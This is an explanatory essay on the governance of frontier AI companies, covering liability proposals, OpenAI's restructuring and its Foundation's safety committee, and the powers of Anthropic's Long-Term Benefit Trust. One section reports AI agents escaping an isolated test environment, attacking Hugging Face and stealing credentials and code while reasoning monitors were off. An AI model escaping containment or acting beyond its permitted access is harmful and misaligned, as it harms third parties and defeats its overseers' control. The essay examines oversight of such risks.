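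Strine would address the knowledge gap with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if the victim can't prove carelessness. He would start with this rule and perhaps relax it once companies have reliable ways to show that they acted safely. No official would need to judge a model in advance, and the company, which knows the most, would have a financial reason to take precautions. To stop companies from using subsidiaries with no money to avoid liability, Strine would make parent companies and, if necessary, individual investors pay. But compensation comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

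Law is also slow. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in Fortune that Congress and the executive branch, even at their best, could not write laws fast enough to govern AI. Anthropic, which supports regulation, wrote in February 2026 that discussions of safety had yet to make meaningful progress at the federal level, where competitiveness and growth had become the priorities. Some politicians have changed their minds. Rishi Sunak organised the first AI Safety Summit as British prime minister in 2023. Olson (2025) reports in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* that two years later he said "The right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were volunteering their models for testing.

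The slowness of legislation can be a reason to start early, as the decades lost in cybersecurity suggest. A campaign for a law may also have some effect before the law passes. The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted by City Journal, writes that companies adopt voluntary rules partly to avoid government intervention. But companies may offer just enough to make legislators lose interest.

Until effective laws exist, someone has to make decisions about risky models, and boards have the authority to do it. Despite his doubts, Tallarita thought good governance could help "in the transitional phase". He advised AI companies to choose directors who see the risks differently from the developers, and to reward them for spending time on the job and debating openly. He thought OpenAI's old board may have had too many AI experts for this, and the new one too many conventional business people. McDonnell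 and Rozenshtein see a risk in relying on such improvements, because unusual governance may lull regulators into a false sense of security. Advocates who praise a company's board could therefore make a law harder to pass.

### Using law to strengthen boards

Gadinis accepts that OpenAI's corporate form failed, but argues that because companies already write most of the rules for AI, the law should make them write those rules properly. He published this proposal on 18 May 2026, the day a jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI. In July, *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) argued more broadly that corporate law already regulates AI, noting that Musk and Altman fought over the technology's future through claims about charitable purpose and fiduciary duty.

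His "social business judgment standard" builds on what courts already do when they examine whether directors took a major decision seriously, such as selling the company. It would have three parts:

- **Policy choice:** the company sets its safety policy through a structured and transparent process, with expert input on record, named decision-makers and written reasons.
- **Organised action:** particular people have responsibility for carrying the policy out, and senior officers answer for what happens when a model crosses a danger threshold.
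- **Monitoring:** the company audits its own compliance and reports the results to a board committee with the independence and expertise to act.

In the hypothetical launch described earlier, the chief executive planned to release a model that had failed a biological weapons test. Under Gadinis's standard, a named officer would have to answer for the failed test, and the board committee should hear of it through the company's monitoring. If the company launched anyway, its records would show who made that decision and why.

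Directors could follow every step of the standard and still approve a dangerous release, because Gadinis does not want Congress to decide what AI should or shouldn't do. His article also leaves open who could sue a careless board. If only shareholders could, the only people able to challenge a launch in court would be those with the most to gain from it.

Caputo proposes protecting the staff who test models, much as American law has protected independent agencies from the president. The Federal Reserve, for example, funds itself with interest on government securities. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause, so a president who wants an economic boom before an election can't simply replace them.

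OpenAI's safety staff had no such protection when Caputo wrote in October 2024. Its Preparedness Team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appointed after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, which left little time to build experience, and the framework did not protect members from removal. The board relied on these people for the information it needed to check the chief executive. If the advisory group decided that a danger the testers found was not a real problem, it could recommend doing nothing.

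Caputo suggests requiring the board to approve appointments to these teams and protecting their members from dismissal. The company would also set aside money for them that did not depend on its growth, so that they could oppose a launch without risking their jobs. He admits that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards beneficial products. American courts have been moving against independent agencies for similar reasons.

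Protected safety staff would help with the problem Toner described, a board that could not trust what it was told. They would help much less if engineers walked out or an investor refused to provide more money. If a company adopts these protections voluntarily, it can probably withdraw them, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Caputo himself thinks that outside regulation would still be necessary and that democratic oversight would serve the public better than internal rules.

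McDonnell and Rozenshtein would also use law to change how companies compete. Regulators could inspect well-governed developers less often, give them more freedom in designing safety tests or prefer them for government contracts. In the most extreme version, every AI developer would need a federal charter, which a regulator could revoke if the company behaved unsafely. An engineer who disliked a cautious board could then no longer move to an American rival that lacked similar governance, although a developer abroad could still hire them.

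## Has OpenAI's nonprofit regained a real power to stop a release?

California and Delaware have used the law to strengthen OpenAI's board. In October 2025 their attorneys general let the company restructure on condition that its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and could halt a model's release. The chair of the Foundation's safety committee has since testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and outsiders see little of what they do.

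### The plan to end the charity's control

In September 2024, the directors who took over after Altman's return gave the board's Safety and Security Committee formal authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Altman, previously a member, was no longer on the committee, according to The Verge Today.

In the same month, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to remove its core business from the charity's control, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). Under the plan OpenAI set out in December, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the charity would hire its own staff to work on causes such as health care and education. This would have left the charity with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement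 on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

OpenAI said it needed the change to raise more money. SoftBank led a $40 billion investment round in March 2025 and could invest less if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025).

OpenAI could not simply go ahead with the conversion, because state attorneys general protect the assets of charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. In December, the California attorney general's office wrote to OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", and asked what they were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them. Meta, a competitor, urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the conversion, arguing that start-ups would otherwise claim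 the tax privileges of a charity until they began to make money.

The plan's opponents had different aims. In April 2025 more than 50 Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion. According to the San Francisco Foundation, which helped lead the effort, they wanted him to calculate the full market value of the charity's assets and have OpenAI transfer that amount to independent nonprofits. This could have produced an enormous sum for good causes, but it would not have given anyone the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

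The Not For Private Gain campaign focused more on who would control the technology. Its organisers include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and lawyers from two advocacy groups. They sent an open letter to both attorneys general in April 2025. Other former OpenAI employees also spoke out.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control of the new company after all, although the limits on investors' profits would be removed. Delaware News attributes this change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. It is hard to tell how much the campaigners contributed. Jennings had started her review six months before the April petition, and Musk was already suing to block the conversion. But advocates had given both offices detailed objections, and the final terms addressed many of them.

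### What the charity kept

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain compared the result with the old structure and with the plan of December 2024, and the main differences were these:

| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Managed the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints all company directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
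| What directors put first | The mission | At best, a balance between the mission and shareholders | The mission on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| Artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the charity to govern | No special rights | No special rights beyond those above |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' limits | Roughly 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

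The nonprofit therefore has much more power than OpenAI first proposed, but less than it had in 2023. For example, the company's directors can consider shareholders' returns when deciding how to lobby on AI laws, even though those laws could affect safety.

The 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026 it was worth close to $200 billion. The Foundation will also receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

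This wealth gives even a director who cares only about the charity a reason to dislike delays. If postponing a model cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the extra shares make this worse by rewarding fast growth. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but it is hard to check whether they do.

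The company also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter as its guiding principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This could ease the fear that a careful company will only lose its place to a rival. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally defines its structure, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company.

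### Who can halt a release, and on what grounds

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors while the Foundation holds these shares, and the board can also remove directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create other shares that can vote on directors.

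Other shareholders have a limited way around this. Shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements. If each share carries one vote, investors who wanted to remove a cautious director against the Foundation's wishes would need about nine-tenths of the shares it doesn't own. That would be difficult today, but easier if OpenAI issued new shares and the Foundation's 26% stake shrank.

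The agreement doesn't list the grounds on which the Safety and Security Committee may halt a release or order other safeguards. The committee can act even if a model has passed OpenAI's own tests, so it doesn't have to prove that the company broke a rule. It only has to base its decision on safety or security and make it for the sake of the mission.

OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security", though. The agreement provides for the committee to have "an effective approval right" over company actions in this area, but leaves the details to an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. This right would almost certainly cover a model that helps people build biological weapons. It is less clear whether it covers a military contract or the decision to train a model in a way that makes its reasoning harder to monitor.

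Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, gets the same safety information as the company's directors, which would not help if managers withheld information from all of them. The Foundation has a broader right to information. The company must give it free access to research, models and employees where the Foundation reasonably needs them, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is necessary. The Foundation could use this right to get the committee full-time investigators, so if the committee has none, the Foundation's directors are partly to blame.

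### How a release decision works

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the Safety and Security Committee can then intervene.

Suppose OpenAI were the company in the earlier example, with a model due out next Tuesday that helps novices make a biological weapon. The advisory group should recommend against the launch. Altman could go ahead anyway, because the decision is his, as Stokel-Walker confirms. Kolter's committee could then meet and order a halt, and nobody at the company would have the right to overrule it. If the company still launched the model, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman.

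The committee could do all this before Tuesday, but only if it knew about the failed test and was confident enough to act on it. An employee who consulted the framework would not even learn that the committee can stop a launch. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated it between April 2025 and September 2026, so the framework didn't mention the powers that the attorneys general had secured, or that OpenAI now consisted of a charity and a separate company.

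The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's own testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He also said that the company had never pushed back.

This is more than many critics expected. In October 2025 Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is such evidence, but he did not name the models in the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, and the public doesn't know how long the delays lasted or whether they came before or after the restructuring. If nobody pushed back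 against the delays, they also don't show what would happen if the committee opposed a launch that was wanted by Altman, the staff and the investors, who together defeated the board in 2023.

### A danger that came before release

A serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026 did not involve a release. About 700 agents running on OpenAI models, including some unreleased ones, escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied some of the company's private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

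OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The software that monitors models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests.

The power to halt a release would not have helped here, because OpenAI was still testing. But the committee also has authority over development and can require safeguards, so it could have insisted on monitoring or better isolation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

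Part-time directors who review models shortly before launch are poorly placed to catch this kind of problem. They would need regular reports on failures during training and testing, and someone working for them who could interpret those reports.

### How independent are the directors?

Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders. He was the only such director when OpenAI restructured, and the agreement gave the Foundation a year to find a second.

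In September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to meet the requirement.

Christiano is a strong choice for the committee because he understands what it is judging. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control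 of AI to an acceptable level. He will keep advising the government, but not on OpenAI or any model evaluations, so the government loses some of his help.

All but two of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and those two can't do much if the others disagree. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides for itself whether a business connection compromises a director's independence. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

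The Foundation's powers still have some value despite the overlap. A director who sits on both boards must still put the mission first on safety, and may be better informed than an outsider. But at the Foundation, that director would have to judge a company they also help run. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the charity a "grantmaking organization". If the other directors see it the same way, they are unlikely to look for problems.

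Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, worries that directors may be dazzled by profit, though she still thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier plan, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish much. The unpublished contract and Kolter's unexplained delays are examples. OpenAI also didn't answer when CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

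The powers may not last in their present form. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Jesse Fried, one of the two Harvard scholars who criticise mission guardians, thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the deal if investors dislike the structure. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to value the charity's assets independently before any listing and to examine whether the Foundation is independent enough.

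### Who can enforce the mission?

Bonta can take OpenAI to San Francisco Superior Court if it breaks the agreement, which neither side can end without the other's consent. The agreement applies only to his office and the Foundation, so an advocate who thinks OpenAI has broken a promise can complain to Bonta but probably can't sue. Jennings has similar authority in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. She considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be all of humanity.

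The attorneys general also have ways to learn what is happening. In California, senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors, and he can hire experts to examine the change at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement gives him no veto, so if he objected, he would have to persuade a judge.

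Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose as a private citizen, arguing that the company had abandoned it for profit. *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, a letter from Public Citizen, highlights one of his supporting arguments, that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. Musk first sought to block the restructuring, but by the trial he wanted the court to dismantle the profit-making business and remove Altman.

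On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Gadinis reported in Fortune that day that the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. An appeal was still possible at that point. Because the verdict was about timing, it didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it doesn't stop an attorney general from raising that question. The trial was still useful to outsiders because Kolter and Taylor had to answer questions under oath about how the charity supervises the company.

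Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing models it knew were dangerous without proper safeguards and of misleading the public about how carefully it tested them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

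IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the company and the Foundation as defendants, so the state is suing both OpenAI and the body that was supposed to supervise it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a vast number of them. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports, and that could cost far more.

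OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. A spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened. Other developers have had similar incidents, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's arguably the most serious. No court has ruled on the allegations.

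The two reported claims are unfair business practices and public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta could bring both against an ordinary company that no charity controls. Neither claim alleges a breach of the 2025 agreement, even though the agreement covers this kind of decision. He may have found the general laws easier to use, since he would not have to show what the company's directors were thinking when they made safety decisions.

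The dispute also shows that the agreement's regular meetings guarantee little. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. Part-time directors who rely on the company's goodwill may not get much better answers than an attorney general with subpoena power.

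Bonta is also asking a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If the court does so, a judge will have a say in work that the 2025 agreement left to Kolter's committee.

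## Would Anthropic's trust hold if founders and investors opposed it?

Anthropic has no charity above it and relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors but do not run the company. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that in November 2023 worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic, and he said no. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought such a crisis was possible there.

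Much more money now depends on whether the trust holds. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion from a private share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. The market valued the company at more than $1 trillion. Each of the seven founders holds a stake worth over $20 billion, and the 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. If Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons and its share price falls, all of these people lose money.

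### Who the trustees are

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares, Class T, with the right to elect some of the directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. At the end of 2023, the trust elected only one of the five directors.

The trust is meant to have five trustees. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* (2026). In October 2026 there were four, as UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports:

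- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October

Trustees have come and gone quickly. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 but was no longer listed as a trustee in October. Departures have removed most of the trust's knowledge of AI safety. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, said the trust's two AI safety experts had left and nobody had replaced them. One of them, Paul Christiano, now sits on the safety committee of OpenAI's charity.

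Anthropic told investors that its trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety, although Stubbs has written about AI's unreliability in research and advises the US government on defence technology. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be enough to choose directors, because a trustee can judge a candidate's character and experience without understanding how a model works. The lack of safety specialists would matter more if the trustees had to decide whether their directors were right to approve a risky release. They would then need technical advice from someone other than the managers who wanted the release.

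### What each kind of share can vote on

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes:

| Class | Main holders | What they can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; founders also own some | General matters, with one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
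| N | Strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust does not choose. Class E, F and T shares carry votes but no right to any of the company's money.

The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if the company issues more Class A shares, the voting weight of the single Class F share adjusts to keep the same proportion. The founders could therefore sell most of their stock and still outvote everyone else.

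The founders first have to agree among themselves. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can normally decide how Founder LLC votes, so Dario Amodei needs three others to agree with him. If no position wins a majority, Founder LLC generally votes in the same proportions as the holders of Class A shares, so a split among the founders leaves the decision to other investors.

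The founders' share was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's listing documents and finds no such share in the first. Public investors would have had more power under that draft, since nobody would have held an automatic majority on general matters.

The founders' privilege has no expiry date, but it can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days later. Class A holders would then elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors and would probably become much more powerful, because no other holder would have a guaranteed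 majority.

### Who fills the seven seats

NPR reports that the trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, which sounds like control. An Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News gives a more detailed account of the same filing:

| Seats | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | The trust |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Shareholders, with the same majority |
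| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent | The trust, but only with the committee's consent |

The two accounts are compatible if the trust's four seats include the last one in the table. The trust then has a formal majority, as Anthropic told investors, but it can fill or empty only three seats without anyone's permission. The founders also control three, so the remaining director could break a tie.

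The founders are expected to control the nominating committee, which limits the trust's power. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has enough power over the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, and that it has used the exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, one of its founders and Dario Amodei's sister.

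The trust still has to nominate the seventh director, so the founders can't choose that person alone. Each side can reject the other's favourite, so the seat will probably go to someone both find acceptable. Neither side can remove the director alone, which gives the director some freedom to disagree with both.

The trust put at least two of the current directors on the board. It appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). In April 2026 it nominated Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, the South Korean newspaper Asia Today (2026) reports. When Narasimhan joined, the board also included the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, which has invested in Anthropic. It is less clear who chose Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. He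 and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee.

Hastings and Narasimhan have both run large companies, and Narasimhan has dealt with strict regulators and products that can kill people. But the trust has not appointed an AI safety researcher to the board. A director who knows how drug trials work may still be reluctant to overrule engineers who say their model is ready.

### The trust's directors want a delay

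Suppose Anthropic is about to release a powerful new model. The three directors chosen by the trust want two more months of testing, but all seven founders want to launch now. The three directors elected by shareholders side with the founders, who can replace them if they don't.

A board normally acts by majority vote, and management can carry on with its plans unless the board stops it. The trust's directors therefore need four votes to block the founders, who need only prevent that majority.

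If the seventh director votes for the delay, it passes four to three. The board can order Dario Amodei to wait and dismiss him if he refuses. The trustees could not do either themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust would not be able to dismiss employees even with its full powers. But its directors can if one more director votes with them, so the trust has an indirect way to do it.

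The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors, and the nominating committee can veto the seventh director's removal but cannot order it. Other investors could sell their shares or sue, but the July 2026 Delaware ruling would make a lawsuit harder to win because it gives the directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, so they could hardly claim to be surprised if it did.

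If the seventh director sides with the founders instead, the launch goes ahead and the trust can do little about it. The trust could replace its own three directors, but they already agree with it. It would need the consent of a committee the founders control to replace the seventh. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the board would have to remove directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

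An empty seventh seat would also help the founders, because the vote on the delay would then be tied at three to three, and a tied motion normally fails. If the committee could keep the seat empty by rejecting every nominee, the founders would not need a sympathetic director.

The trust is in a much better position when the founders want the delay and investors oppose it, because investors can't elect a majority of the board or outvote Founder LLC. Anthropic's structure protects a cautious management from investors, but it does far less to protect the public if management is incautious.

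### How the founders could end the trust

Founders who lost the vote on the delay could try to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. A single founder could therefore block it, even if the other six and every investor wanted to end the trust.

If the Class F share counts with its usual weight in the shareholder vote, the seven founders would already have the majority they need. If it doesn't, they would need support from other shareholders, probably starting with their own staff. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over a safety delay, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Thezvi also reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' help. Employees' Class E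 shares carry votes only on limited matters, which may include this one.

Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders (well above half) could change the trust and its powers, or end it, without the trustees' consent. The lawyer John Morley and his colleagues described this as "a kind of failsafe", in a passage quoted by the same forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic did not publish the exact threshold. The post raised the concern that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions, might use this power, but Anthropic said that neither company held voting shares.

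The new rule gives the trustees more protection from investors, who can no longer remove them unless every founder agrees. But if the founders are united, they now need only a majority of shareholders to remove the trustees, and they may already have it. The trustees are therefore least secure when they oppose the whole founding team, which is also when the public would need them most.

Dissolving the trust would still be an awkward way to win an argument over two months of testing. The founders would have to organise a shareholder vote, and the delay might be nearly over by the time it was held. They would also have to publicly abolish the safeguard they had advertised to investors, customers and staff. The threat of dissolution might work better, since a director who knew that the founders could end the trust might settle for two weeks of tests instead of two months.

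The founders could also threaten to resign, as Altman's supporters at OpenAI did in 2023. If all seven left and took many engineers with them, the company could collapse even if the board won the vote. Anthropic's staff have at least as much money at stake as OpenAI's did. But Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that many of them joined because safety was "the guiding light". Some might side with the trust, especially if its directors showed them the test results.

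### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Some critics think the greater danger is that a body like Anthropic's trust will have too much power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, written six months before the listing, count the trustees among the "mission guardians" who may override investors. Fried and Reiter accept the usual concern that guardians may do too little because they give in to the investors, partners and staff their company depends on, but argue that guardians can also do too much.

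Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, known for its progressive politics. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to leave it with its own board, controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity, while Unilever kept control of operations and finances.

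Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board, led by its chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors considered those sales inconsistent with the brand's social mission.

Opponents responded by boycotting Unilever and Ben & Jerry's, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. An activist investor got involved, and lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

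The directors also failed to achieve their own goal. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling Ben & Jerry's ice cream permanently in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories. The licensee no longer needed the directors' consent to renew, as it had before they acted. Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for this combination of harming investors and defeating one's own purpose.

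Fried and Reiter attribute this to guardians' incentives. A director appointed by investors can lose the job for destroying value, and often earns more if the share price rises. Guardians have neither incentive, and nobody can pay them for serving the mission well, because a benefit to society is harder to measure than a profit. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", who answer only to themselves. They may misjudge how the other side will respond, and nobody can stop them before the damage is done.

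Most companies that combine business with a mission avoid this conflict. The clothing company Patagonia is controlled by a body with a mission but has no outside investors to harm. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk does have investors, but the foundation that controls it has aims close to theirs. Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies Fried and Reiter know of with such a sharp conflict.

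Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as another case of double trouble, partly because many of the most safety-minded researchers later left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Only Anthropic had avoided such a crisis, and they suggest this may be because its investors could dismiss the trustees, a power they call a "kill switch".

### Does the threat of removal make guardians wiser?

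Fried and Reiter argue that guardians who can lose their positions have to consider how their decisions could hurt other people. Mittal and her colleagues had less reason to hold back because Unilever could not vote them out. If it could have, they might have complained privately about the Israeli licence and kept their power to refuse consent. A removal clause could therefore protect a mission by discouraging its defenders from starting a fight they would lose.

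But Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that a kill switch limits the good that guardians can do as well as the harm, and makes it more likely that they will do too little. This is close to Tallarita's objection. The clause discourages both reckless and necessary interventions, because either would anger the founders.

The new dissolution rule strengthens the objection. When investors had the power to dissolve the trust, trustees had to avoid costing them too much money, and founders who disliked a delay still had to persuade a supermajority. Now nobody can dissolve the trust without the founders, who also run the company, so trustees who want to keep their positions have to worry most about upsetting the managers they are supposed to check. Investors have lost most of the protection that Fried and Reiter recommended to them.

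The historical evidence is also thin. Fried and Reiter rely on two failures. The one at Ben & Jerry's came after its guardians had worked for two decades without a public crisis. The other, at OpenAI, is a doubtful example of guardians who cared too much about their mission. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly for safety, but Helen Toner and the lawyers who reviewed the dismissal both said the board was not trying to slow OpenAI's work. Fried also discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

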